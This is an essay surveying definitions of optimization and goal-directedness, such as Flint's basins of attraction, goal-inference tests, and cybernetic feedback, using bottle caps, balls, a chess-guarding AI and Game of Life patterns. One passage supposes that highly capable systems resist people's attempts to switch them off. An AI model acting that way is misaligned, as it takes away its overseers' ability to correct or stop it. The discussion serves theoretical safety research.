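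The direct path gives odds of about 940 to 1 for "agent". The clumsy path to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. A simple turning rule explains the path along the walls better than the tempting idea that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

The last two rows show where the method is weak. Guessing 100 random moves at 2 bits each would take 200 bits, which is shorter than either description. The method still favours "device" because it can only choose between "agent" and "device". The path that changes balloons counts as an agent's only because the experimenters allowed agents to change goals. Without that, the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the device description is shorter. So a result of "device" can also mean that the observer hasn't thought of the right kind of agent.

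Letting a device be any computer program causes another difficulty, because some programs plan routes. If a route planner takes 60 bits to write and the dock's square takes 7, then a device description of the robot never needs more than 67 bits, and the agent description can never lead by more than 32. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing device descriptions for computing time. But agent descriptions aren't penalized for the time their planning takes, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a larger penalty on goals, for example counting each bit of a goal's description twice. A rock's classification could then depend on the size of that penalty, which nothing about the rock determines.

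### Behaving like a bottle cap

A predictive definition also has to deal with trivial objectives. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's "behavioral objective" as roughly the one that a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover. For a bottle cap, this might be an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a general version of this. They represent a system only by its outputs in response to its inputs, and pair it with an imagined environment in which some event counts as success. The system behaves like an ideal agent if no other behaviour would make success more likely. They show that a behaviour is the only best one for some such environment exactly when it is deterministic (involves no chance). For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine an environment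 in which any departure from it leads to failure. A random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is a best behaviour, each of those does just as well, so it can't be the only best one.

This result separates deterministic systems from random ones, but not agents from non-agents. A bottle cap that always does the same thing has a goal that determines its behaviour completely, while somebody who decides by tossing a coin doesn't. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" for recognizing agents by their behaviour, and say that Orseau and colleagues' test is one that has to overcome it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

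A length penalty solves this problem for trivial objectives. The objective "behave exactly as this object behaves" has to include a description of how the object behaves. If this takes 20 bits for the cap, and "it earns a point for doing the following" takes another 5, the agent description takes 25 bits, so the 20-bit mechanical description is preferred. The same happens with any other object, because the trivial objective always contains the mechanical description plus something extra. The penalty therefore rules out the trivial objective without anyone having to decide which goals are sensible. McGregor and colleagues don't have such a penalty, and acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which of the possible goals is better to attribute. They suspect that the answer depends on the limited resources of real agents.

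Related work tests whether a description is consistent with a system's behaviour, rather than whether it predicts that behaviour best. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They stress that the observer imposes these beliefs from outside and that they may be trivial. If keeping water in a bottle counts as regulation, the cap can presumably be interpreted as having trivial beliefs. Consistency is therefore an even weaker requirement than prediction and excludes very little on its own.

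### What if you have the source code?

In the post on bottle caps, Filan rejected predictive definitions because they fail when an engineer needs them. Someone with a program's source code can compute its behaviour mechanically, so assuming the program has a goal doesn't help predict what it will do. Under a strict reading of the definition, a program would stop being an optimizer once somebody understood it well enough.

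Dennett's reply about the Martians applies here too, since the pattern exists even if the engineer doesn't need it. Computing time also matters, because working out a chess program's moves from its code can take billions of steps, while predicting that it will probably beat me takes none. But these replies only defend the definition. Filan also wanted a check that works before anyone runs the program, and comparing predictions requires some behaviour to predict.

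Reading goals from a program's internals is also hard. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is crude, since these networks only sorted points into two groups and had no goals in any interesting sense. The researchers who found the Sokoban network's plan worked with its activations and had a much more detailed idea of what to look for.

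### Simple choices and lucky objects

Kenton and colleagues also object that Orseau and colleagues' test can't recognize an agent that makes a very simple choice. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour takes 1 bit to describe, and no goal can describe it in less. The same problem arises with the warehouse robot's first 17 moves. One can reply that a single left turn is weak evidence of a goal, so the test gives the right result. But the objection stands if the question is whether the thing is an optimizer, and not whether we can tell.

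Their other objection is that the test depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count objects that are optimal by accident, such as the rock in the pipe. With the lengths above, the test would classify an ordinary rock correctly, because the description "it stays where it is" is short. The objection is stronger for complicated objects. Suppose somebody copies the robot's 254-bit table of directions into a machine that can only look things up. Until the shelves move, the machine behaves exactly like the robot, so the test classifies them the same way.

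### Boiling bubbles

A commenter on Filan's post took the most radical position, that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. From the outside, bubbles in a pot of boiling water behave much like bacteria. The bubbles appear, move towards lower pressure, grow, split, sometimes merge, and disappear at the surface, while bacteria move towards sugar, grow, divide and die. Yet some people care about bacteria, and nobody minds turning off the stove. The commenter thinks this is because we know how bubbles work and can make more whenever we like. If we understood worms equally well, their wriggling might stop looking like suffering.

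Another participant replied that one can completely understand a program that runs UCB, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options, and build it at will, yet it still seems to be an optimization algorithm. This is a good counterexample to the claim that understanding something makes it stop looking like an optimizer. The commenter's explanation also concerns sympathy more than prediction. "It seeks low pressure" predicts no more about a bubble than "it rises and expands", whether or not we feel sorry for the bubble, so the predictive definition can exclude it. The bacterium is less clear, and whether it counts as an optimizer may depend on how much of its behaviour we want to predict.

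### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replaced the choice between "agent" and "device" with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. To calculate it, they model the system as a set of causes and effects and pick out a decision and a possible goal. For every level of success the system could reach, they find the most random behaviour that reaches it. The score is how much better the most accurate of these behaviours predicts what the system actually does, compared with random guessing.

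MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits. If it always does, it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. This limit is close to Kenton and colleagues' point about simple choices, but MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a limit on the evidence, and say that a low score doesn't prove that there is no goal. They also tested agents that had to cross a grid beside a cliff. When they raised the rate of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score for the intended goal fell from about 3.5 bits to 0.01. The score also fell when they made the goal easier by enlarging the target area, from 54.5 bits for one square to 27.3 for four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

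Measuring goals over variables other than the system's own actions excludes trivial objectives without a length penalty. For a bottle cap, the goal would have to concern the water, not whether the cap stays on.

The cap's score depends on how we model it. If it has only one option, staying where it is, the score is 0. But if we model it as choosing between "stay on" and "come off", it always chooses the one that keeps the water in, and scores 1 bit, as much as the perfect mouse. It also scores 1 bit for the goal of spilling the water, because the measure gives the worst possible performance the same score as the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign could separate the two. If we model the marble as choosing among four directions at every step, it scores up to 2 bits per step for heading to the centre of the bowl. The measure compares the goal only with random guessing,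 whereas a test against devices would compare it with "things roll downhill".

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise the measure using similar cases. They replace the mouse with a stone that wants cheese but can't move, so optimal and random behaviour are the same. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, which may already settle this case. Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices may lead to different states that are all equally good for its goal, so whether it "affects" the goal depends on how we set up the model. They suggest that a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues might help, because it compares a system's behaviour with the best it could do given its abilities. But a stone can only lie still, so its behaviour already matches the best it could do.

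Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would take the same path through a small grid in each case. A bottle cap's goal could equally well be to keep water in or to keep dust out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a model fits a system. They would rather observe systems in simulated environments under varying conditions and look for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goal is.

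## Moving to a few end states from many starting states

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set of states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The definition applies to a whole system, and it doesn't require imagining the world without the object or comparing two descriptions of it.

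The system has to include everything that takes part. Flint imagines sealing a building crew in a chamber with food, power, materials, a blueprint and some incentive to follow it. The contents of the chamber tend to turn into a house, and if somebody removes a wall, the crew puts up another. Flint asks only whether the chamber as a whole keeps heading for a house, without singling out the crew as the optimizer. Billiard balls bouncing around a table fail this test, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

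### A program that recovers from a wrong number

Flint's strongest case is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which means taking repeated small steps down the slope of a function. The function is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. The program starts with the estimate x = 1 and keeps replacing it:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The part after 0.001 is the slope. The first step takes the estimate to 1.004, and after about 1,300 steps the slope is so close to zero that the program stops.

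Suppose somebody uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 3 while the program is running. The next step lowers it to 2.916, and later steps keep lowering it. The final answer agrees with the undisturbed one to eight decimal places. Flint points out that this is unusual. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using will probably crash it or produce a wrong page.

Flint takes the starting states to be every number that the variable can hold, which is too many for the step size in the essay. Overwriting the estimate with any number from 0.01 to 15.8 does lead to the right answer. But if we overwrite it with −1, the program ends at −1.414, which also makes the function zero but isn't the intended answer. If we overwrite it with 0, the slope is exactly zero and the program stops immediately. If we overwrite it with a number above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last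 and the estimates diverge. These failures are consistent with the definition, since Flint stresses that every basin has an outer rim and says that a system pushed beyond its rim "dies".

A review posted under *The ground of optimization* notes that this is nearly the standard idea of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, as Flint acknowledges. The reviewer also finds "despite perturbations" redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin must reach the target. That is right if the configuration space includes everything a perturbation can change. But if we describe the program only by x, a perturbation can also change the step size, and we can't predict the result from the basin for x.

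### The ball in numbers

A ball in a valley full of thick mud is the simplest case to calculate. Its distance from the bottom shrinks according to

x(t) = x₀ × e^(−t/τ)

where x₀ is the starting distance and τ is the time in which the distance falls to 37% of what it was. Let τ be 1 second, and suppose that the ball starts somewhere in a 1-metre stretch with the bottom in the middle. After 1 second its possible positions occupy 37 centimetres. After 6.9 seconds they occupy 1 millimetre, because ln(1,000) is 6.9. The spread has shrunk by a factor of 1,000, which is 10 bits along one dimension.

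If the ball starts at the edge of the stretch and somebody pushes it 10 centimetres outwards after 3 seconds, it still reaches the central millimetre, but after 8.5 seconds instead of 6.9.

The program follows almost the same law. Once the estimate is near the square root of 2, each step removes 1.6% of the remaining error, so any given error falls to 37% of its size in about 62 steps. A definition based on convergence can therefore hardly include the program and exclude the ball. Any distinction between them has to be based on something else, such as the mechanism that makes each one converge.

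The 10-bit score depends on when we measure the spread. After 13.8 seconds the spread is a thousandth of a millimetre and the score is 20 bits. In the formula, though not in a real valley, the spread keeps shrinking and the score keeps rising forever.

### Caps, rocks and lakes

In a reply to a reader, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the sizes of the target set and the basin. In bits, this is log2(basin/target).

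For the bottle, *The ground of optimization* takes the configuration space to be all arrangements of the water molecules, inside or outside. The basin and the target set are both the set of arrangements with the water inside, so their ratio is 1 and the score is 0 bits. An ordinary cap doesn't bring back a molecule that we move outside. Flint treats the rock on the beach the same way, because its molecules start out bound together and stay bound.

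The cap scored 10 bits earlier because we compared it with an open bottle. Here the cap stays on, and we compare only where the water can start with where it ends.

The valley with a lake differs from the cap because rain that lands anywhere on its slopes runs down into the lake. If the slopes and the lake together cover 50 square kilometres and the lake covers half a square kilometre, the water ends up in a hundredth of the area, a reduction of 6.6 bits. A dam that creates the same lake gets the same score, so the definition separates both from the cap without referring to who made them.

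Whether the rock in the pipe is part of an optimizing system depends on which starting states we consider. If the rock is already stuck, the water behind it stays where it is, as in the bottle. But if the current would carry a loose rock from anywhere along 10 metres of pipe into the one narrow centimetre where it sticks, then the rock, the pipe and the current form an optimizing system that tends toward a blocked pipe.

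| System | Starting states | Target set | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in mud | 1 metre | 1 millimetre | 10.0 |
| Marble in a bowl | 700 squares | 4 squares | 7.5 |
| Capped bottle | Water inside | Water inside | 0 |
| Rock on a beach | Molecules bound together | Molecules bound together | 0 |
| Valley or dam with a lake | Rain on 50 km² | Lake of 0.5 km² | 6.6 |
| Loose rock in a pipe | 10 metres of pipe | 1 centimetre | 10.0 |

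The bottle cap fails Flint's definition of an optimizing system only when the target concerns the water. One reader of the essay observed that a plastic cap springs back when squeezed slightly, so it converges on its own shape from many slightly squashed ones. The same reader asked about a metal bar, in which heat spreads from the hot parts to the cold until the temperature is even. The cap and the bar are both optimizing systems by Flint's definition, for targets that nobody had thought of.

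### A robot beside the ball

Flint describes optimizing systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. We can see what these properties add by imagining that the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom.

Robustness is the range of disturbances a system can absorb and still reach its target. The ball alone recovers from changes in its position and speed, but not if somebody swaps it for a cube or builds a low wall across the slope. A capable robot would lift the ball over the wall. Flint therefore calls both systems optimizing and ranks the one with the robot higher, with a continuous range of systems in between.

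The robot also adds new ways to fail. Cutting a wire or flipping one bit of critical code can disable it, but this does limited harm because the ball still rolls. A reversed sign in the code is worse because the robot then carries the ball to the top.

This last change is an example of retargetability. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change turns it into another optimizing system with a different target. Changing a few memory cells is enough to retarget the robot. Making the ball roll somewhere else would require reshaping the valley, which is a much larger change. Flint places trees between the robot and the ball, since giving a tree leaves of a different shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells.

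Duality is the extent to which we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate. A tree is harder to divide, because no single part directs its growth towards full size. Flint says a sign of high duality is that the system withstands disturbances to one part but not to the other. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that a well-built AI would survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk, yet would still be the part that optimizes. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

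Flint thinks we should stop asking which part of a system is the optimizer when duality is low. In Filan's liver example, the person and the economy together form an optimizing system for a high bank balance. The liver is necessary for that system, but Flint compares asking whether it does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver does seem to be an optimizer, since it reliably performs its tasks in the body, and that the example was only meant to show that it doesn't optimize income.

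Of Flint's three quantities, retargetability is the most relevant to Filan's original worry. A training procedure that produces a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal is dangerous because the capability doesn't depend on the goal. A valley can't fail in this way, but some passive structures come close to being retargetable. In a marble run with a light flap at the top, moving the flap with a fingertip sends every later marble to the left tray instead of the right. The change is tiny compared with the marble run, though not microscopic, and Flint's essay gives no rule for how small the change must be.

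### What accepting the ball costs

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked Flint about a harder case, which Ngo credited to Ramana Kumar. If we add a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy, does the galaxy become a system that optimizes for a really big black hole in the middle? Flint said yes, and added that even a large planet placed among several small ones would qualify if they all ended up in one lump. Flint said a black hole is a lot like a ball rolling downhill, since it doesn't seem alive and doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles, and concluded that the definition wasn't yet a very good one for agency.

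Dovetail also counts attractors as optimizers. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that this fits poorly with why most people find optimization interesting, which is that it is unusual, surprising or impressive.

As a result, "optimizing system" no longer refers only to agents, and it doesn't refer only to dangerous things either. According to the review under Flint's essay, a theory of "optimization risks" would have to cover pandemics, because bacteria spread, and runaway global warming, because the temperature keeps rising. It would also have to cover bubbles of a different vacuum state, which some physicists have worried that a particle accelerator might set off and which would expand without limit. The ways to prevent these risks have almost nothing in common. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing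 in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball depends on its valley being the right shape.

One reader of the essay tried to use Flint's definition to explain what makes a system dangerous. A task is an environment together with a target set, and an object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. An object is more generally intelligent the more tasks it solves, the more varied they are, and the faster and more reliably it solves them. By this measure, a bottle cap can't gather water at all, a mixing bowl solves one kind of task (gathering marbles), and a capable robot solves a great many. The risk comes from systems that solve so many tasks so robustly that they also resist our attempts to switch them off.

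This seems a better use of the definition than applying it to single objects, but the same reader noticed a gap. An accounting program also solves a task in this sense, since a person with the program forms an optimizing system whose target is correct accounts. The reader suggested requiring the system to reach its target even if the person behaves differently. An accounting program fails that test because it does nothing when the accountant isn't using it.

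### Where the ten bits go

Another reader objected that no closed physical system meets Flint's definition, which requires a large set of starting states to turn into a small set of final ones. In a closed system, the laws of physics never turn two different microstates (complete descriptions of the system, down to the position and speed of every particle) into the same one, so the set of possible microstates can't shrink.

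The ball and basin converge only in the variables we chose to look at. Two balls that start in different places both end up in the central millimetre, but friction warms the mud in slightly different patterns, so a complete description would still tell the two cases apart. A 100-gram ball that drops 10 centimetres releases about 0.1 joules of heat. At room temperature this raises the entropy by roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ bits, while the uncertainty about the ball's position falls by 10 bits.

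The objector's example was a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores. A mushroom grows in it, and if a growing tree is an optimizing system, then a growing mushroom should be one too. But there are vastly more ways to arrange the atoms once the mushroom has grown than before, so the system as a whole has moved into a larger set of states.

Flint had anticipated part of this. If we seal any of the essay's examples in a chamber for long enough, the power runs out and everything decays into a uniform gas, so nothing stays an optimizing system forever. *The ground of optimization* offers two refinements. One assumes that each system has an external power source. The other counts a system as optimizing if it tends towards its target up to some time T. Flint didn't consider the problem serious, because people also describe thermostats without mentioning that the house will eventually decay.

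The time limit deals with eventual decay but not with microstates, because the ball's range of possible microstates doesn't shrink during the first 6.9 seconds either. The power source helps with microstates. If energy can enter the system and heat can leave it, the system's own range of states can shrink while its surroundings become more disordered. But then the system isn't physically closed, and Flint wanted it to be. *Defining optimization* raises a similar problem about ergodic systems, whose states eventually spread out over everything available to them, so optimization in them can only be temporary.

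So we have to say which variables we mean, because the score depends on the choice. A further comment on the essay shows that we can raise any system's score by adding variables that the rules reset to zero at every step. Each added variable makes the basin larger, while the target set stays the same size. A program that only sets a 64-bit variable to 0 scores 64 bits, more than six times as much as our ball, and one that does the same to a million-bit variable scores a million. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate set of variables, but expected that people who start from different assumptions would still disagree.

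The same choice decides whether the universe optimizes for its own heat death. Flint's answer is no, or at most very weakly, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to a uniform gas, so the target set fills most of the basin. But if we count coarse descriptions, such as maps of temperature and density, the uniform state is one among an enormous number, and the universe becomes a strong optimizing system. The reader who asked about the metal bar preferred coarse descriptions because they are what we care about. That is a fair reason, and the ball doesn't converge at all without them, but using them means that the universe counts as an optimizing system along with the ball.

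### A guard that never has to act

The definition also excludes some systems that look like real optimizers. Joe Collman's example is a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and that stops caring once something disturbs it. The target set is the undisturbed position, and so is the basin, because the AI won't put the pieces back. The AI therefore scores 0 bits, the same as the bottle cap.

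Collman concluded that the basin needn't be larger than the target set. Without that condition, the chess guard counts as an optimizing system. The cap and the rock on the beach, which the condition had excluded, then count too, since they also remain where they start.

The superintelligent bottle cap from the comments on Filan's post raises the same difficulty. Unlike an ordinary cap, it would stay on under attack. But a measure based on where the water goes gives both caps 0 bits, because neither brings back a molecule that has escaped.

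The chess guard fits the definition if the configuration space includes threats to the board, such as a cat on the table or a hand reaching for the queen. From many such states, the guard brings the room back to one where nothing is about to touch the board. A locked glass case doesn't remove the cat, but it keeps the chess set just as safe from it. Someone who recorded only the positions of the pieces couldn't tell the case from the guard until a threat arrived that the guard could stop and the case couldn't, such as a burglar with a hammer.

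Robustness would separate the guard from the glass case, and the superintelligent cap from the ordinary one, which the ratio of basin to target doesn't do. But measuring robustness requires deciding which disturbances to count. When the superintelligent cap came up, another commenter objected that boulders do better than people at many tasks in the circumstances likely to occur. A boulder is far better than a human sentry at staying in one place for a thousand years. The sentry does better only if we give extra weight to clever opponents.

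### A solver that answers in one step

Wentworth's main objection was that Flint's definition requires time. A program can minimize a function by differentiating it and solving for the point where the slope is zero. Given (x − 3)² + 5, it finds the slope 2x − 6, sets this to zero and returns x = 3. It never has a bad estimate that it gradually improves, so there is no estimate to overwrite and no recovery to observe. Yet it finds the same minimum as the gradient descent program, usually faster. The mathematical problem of finding a minimum doesn't involve time, and Wentworth thought it would be very surprising if a definition of optimization had to.

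One reply is that the computer has many possible starting states. Before the program runs, the part of memory that will hold the answer could contain anything, and afterwards it contains 3, so the basin is large and the target set is small. But a pocket calculator that adds 2 and 2 also shows 4 whatever was on the display before. If this reasoning makes the solver an optimizer, it makes anything that does arithmetic successfully one too. Requiring recovery from errors in the middle of a calculation would exclude the calculator, but it would also exclude most one-step solvers.

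Wentworth also pointed out that many programs mix the two methods. A program that solves quadratic equations may find a square root by repeatedly improving an estimate, then put the result into a formula. The part that recovers from errors computes the square root, but the program's goal is to solve the equation. An engineer who looked only for convergence would find an optimizing system inside the program and mistake the square root for the program's goal.

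### A traveller with no destination

Ngo's other example was a person who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed the traveller reaches, they try to go faster, so no set of final states can serve as the target. Ngo proposed replacing the target set with a utility function, which assigns a number to each state, and asking whether the system keeps increasing that number despite disturbances.

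Flint conceded that target sets can't handle a system that keeps moving in one direction with no end point. The essay's own example of a person making money has this problem, because a bank balance has no upper limit. But Flint worried that if we could choose any ranking of states, we could always find one that makes a given system an optimizer. Ngo thought this wasn't quite true. If a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe is moved outside the box, nothing else happens, and it is hard to find a function that the rock is increasing, apart from one that gives every state the same value. Flint agreed that the rock's degree of optimization should be zero, and came to think that a version with rankings might be possible if it could measure how tightly a system is constrained.

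Dovetail's later work in this direction, *Order-theoretic optimization*, uses a ranking of a system's states and an ordering of moments in time. A system optimizes when its state moves up the ranking as time passes. The ranking needn't reflect anyone's preferences, since an optimizing system may contain no optimizer. A ball rolling downhill counts as optimizing, according to a footnote. Dovetail works at this level of generality because a theorem with fewer assumptions applies to more real systems, and it hopes to prove such theorems and then apply them to AI.

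The traveller now counts, because its speed increases at every moment. The capped bottle and the chess guard still don't, because they keep the same place in the ranking. A ball sinking in thick mud gets lower at every moment, but a marble in a smooth bowl rolls past the centre and climbs the other side, so for a while it moves down a ranking that favours lower positions. Ranking by total energy solves this, since friction only removes energy.

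An ordering of states can show whether a system is moving up the ordering, but not how strongly it optimizes. Dovetail expects that measuring strength will need something more, such as a probability for each set of states, which would again require choosing a baseline. Orderings alone also don't resolve Flint's worry about trivial objectives. If a process never repeats a state, we can rank its states by when they occur, and the process then always moves up the ranking.

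### Blocks and eaters

Conway's Game of Life is a good test case because its rules can turn two different boards into the same board. Convergence there doesn't depend on ignoring heat, so the objection from entropy doesn't apply. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, matched Flint's examples to patterns on the grid. They don't count a block, a square of four live cells, as an optimizing system because, like a bottle cap, it only persists. They don't count a glider either, because a knock sends it off on a new path, as it would a satellite. They do count an eater, a pattern that can absorb a glider that runs into it and then recover its own shape, and they compare it to the ball in the valley. The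 counterpart of the ball with a robot would be a hypothetical eater that moves around looking for patterns to consume.

They then define robustness for a pattern placed in a context, meaning the rest of the board. The pattern is robust for a property, such as "only the eater is left", within a set of contexts if the board eventually reaches a state with that property from every one of them. Contexts can include disturbances. For example, a glider placed at the right distance at the start will hit the pattern after 50 steps, so nobody has to change the board partway through. A pattern looks more like an optimizing system if it is robust across more contexts and for a narrower property.

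*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* leaves open how to measure the size of these sets, but counting boards gives sensible results here. Suppose gliders are heading for an eater in 1,000 contexts, all of which end with the eater alone on the board. The 1,000 boards become one, so the score is about 10 bits. If a block instead sits among 1,000 different arrangements of other unchanging patterns, every board stays as it is, and the narrowest property that covers all the results contains 1,000 boards. The score is 0 bits, as it was for the cap.

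On an empty board, however, still and repeating patterns do satisfy the definition of robustness. The block is always there at the next step. A blinker, a row of three cells that turns between horizontal and vertical, is back after two steps. A glider is back after four, one square further along. But the set of contexts contains only the empty board, so these patterns satisfy the definition trivially, without having to withstand any variation.

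Adding variety to the starting states doesn't necessarily separate the block from the eater. Suppose each of ten places, far from the block and from each other, may or may not contain a single live cell. That makes 1,024 possible boards. A cell with no neighbours dies at the next step, so all 1,024 turn into the same board, and the block scores 10 bits, as the eater does. Krakovna and Kumar originally listed the empty board as an optimizing system for this kind of reason, but removed it when they realized that any finite pattern would count by the same criterion.

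A reader of their study was content to count all of them. Suppose two planets 20 light years away are about to collide. A universe that contains them converges on the collision whatever people on Earth do, but we can treat the planets and the Earth as separate systems, since neither can affect the other in time. Separating systems in this way seems to handle the block, because the distant cells would die without it. But this requires checking what would happen without the block, a comparison that Flint's definition was supposed to avoid.

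Krakovna and Kumar also define retargetability and give two examples. Turning a glider gun by 90 degrees makes it fire into a different quarter of the board. Some patterns in Life work as computers that read an input from a tape made of cells and write an output, so changing the tape changes the final result. These examples made them suspect a tradeoff between robustness and retargetability. If a small change to the tape gives the computer a new target, a stray glider that hits the tape can do so by accident. This can't happen to an eater or a ball in a valley, because neither has a tape.

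## Requiring feedback, not just a return to rest

Under Flint's definition, the ball and its valley form an optimizing system because the ball returns to the bottom after a shove. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers of biology had considered such cases long before, and many of them also required that something detect how far the system has strayed and correct it.

### Iron filings and Romeo

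In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo's pursuit of Juliet with iron filings drawn to a magnet. Both move in a straight line when nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way round. James concludes that the filings have a fixed path and arrive only if nothing blocks it, while with the lover "it is the end which is fixed".

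The ball behaves like the filings, since a low wall across the slope stops it. The water in the valley is harder to classify because its path to the lake changes with the obstacles. It flows round a boulder, and behind a wall it rises until it spills over the top. A thermostat can respond to a cold room only by turning on the heating, and it can't close an open window. If the test is whether the path can change, the stream does better than the thermostat, though only the thermostat measures anything.

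### Control by the margin of error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, looked at how the correction happens instead of how many paths there are. Their essay became central to cybernetics. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device wasn't a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between a current state and a goal.

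The essay defines behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings, and classifies it first by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from whatever is acting on the object at the time, as when somebody throws a stone. A cap on a standing bottle hardly behaves at all. A ball that rolls back after a shove uses the energy of the shove, so its behaviour is passive. Rosenblueth and colleagues look for purposes only within active behaviour, which excludes the ball before the question of its goal arises.

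Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as heading for a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock doesn't qualify, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands have no final position to reach. A torpedo that homes in on a ship and a snake that strikes at a frog both qualify. The snake strikes so fast that nerve signals about a miss couldn't arrive in time to correct it, whereas the torpedo keeps correcting its course according to the remaining error. This correction is negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

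The energy condition excludes too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a soaring bird as passive because it controls energy that stays in the air around it. But a gull circling in a rising current constantly adjusts its wings, so it seems strange to exclude it along with the ball. Warren McCulloch, another founder of cybernetics, recalls in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that considerations of energy were "immaterial" and that information was what went round the circuit. The gull meets a condition based on information. Whether the ball does too depends on what counts as information, since the slope presses on the ball differently at each point.

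The feedback condition also wrongly excludes some goal-directed behavior. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that the object of a goal may not exist. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse, but no mouse is there to send signals, so no margin of error controls what the cat does. This objection doesn't apply to a ball in a valley, because the low point it rolls toward always exists.

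### Nagel's independent variables

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff tried to define correction without mentioning machinery, using the term "directive correlation". Suppose a ship may turn left or right while a gunner watches it. The turn determines both where the ship will be in a minute and, through the gunner, where the gun will point. Whichever way the ship turns, the shell hits it. The gun's direction and the ship's position are then directively correlated with respect to a hit, because both depend on the same earlier event, the turn, and match whichever way it goes.

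A shove also determines where the ball is and how hard the slope pushes back, and the two match so that the ball ends up at the bottom. Sommerhoff excludes the ball by requiring the matched variables to be independent of each other apart from this link. The gun could point in any direction wherever the ship is, whereas the force on a given ball at a given spot on the slope can have only one value.

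The philosopher Ernest Nagel adopted this requirement. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 1980) gives the example of the water content of blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. Nagel requires such a process to be plastic, meaning it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning it makes up for disturbances. The variables that control it must also be independent of each other over their normal range. He needed this last condition because the marble in the bowl is both plastic and persistent. Without it, he admitted, the term "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and would be superfluous.

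Independence here means that no known law of nature determines one variable from the other. Suppes notes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that this makes the classification relative to current science, which Nagel accepted. Nagel had pointed out that people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed before Newton and reclassified them as physics improved. The ball's status can therefore change while the ball stays the same, which Filan also disliked about definitions based on prediction.

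The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), goes through six readings of the condition and finds a counterexample to each:

- If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the band's length depends on the temperature as well as on gravity.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes, because gravity and the magnet both pull it back.
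- If the two restoring forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood.
- If the restoring force must be independent of the disturbance, the pendulums fail, but so does every good regulator, because its correction matches the disturbance.
- If we ignore any match that the system itself brings about, working regulators pass again, but so does the marble.
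- If the causal link must not be "simple and direct", a sufficiently absurd pendulum passes. Bedau suggests one whose rubber band warms and cools with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

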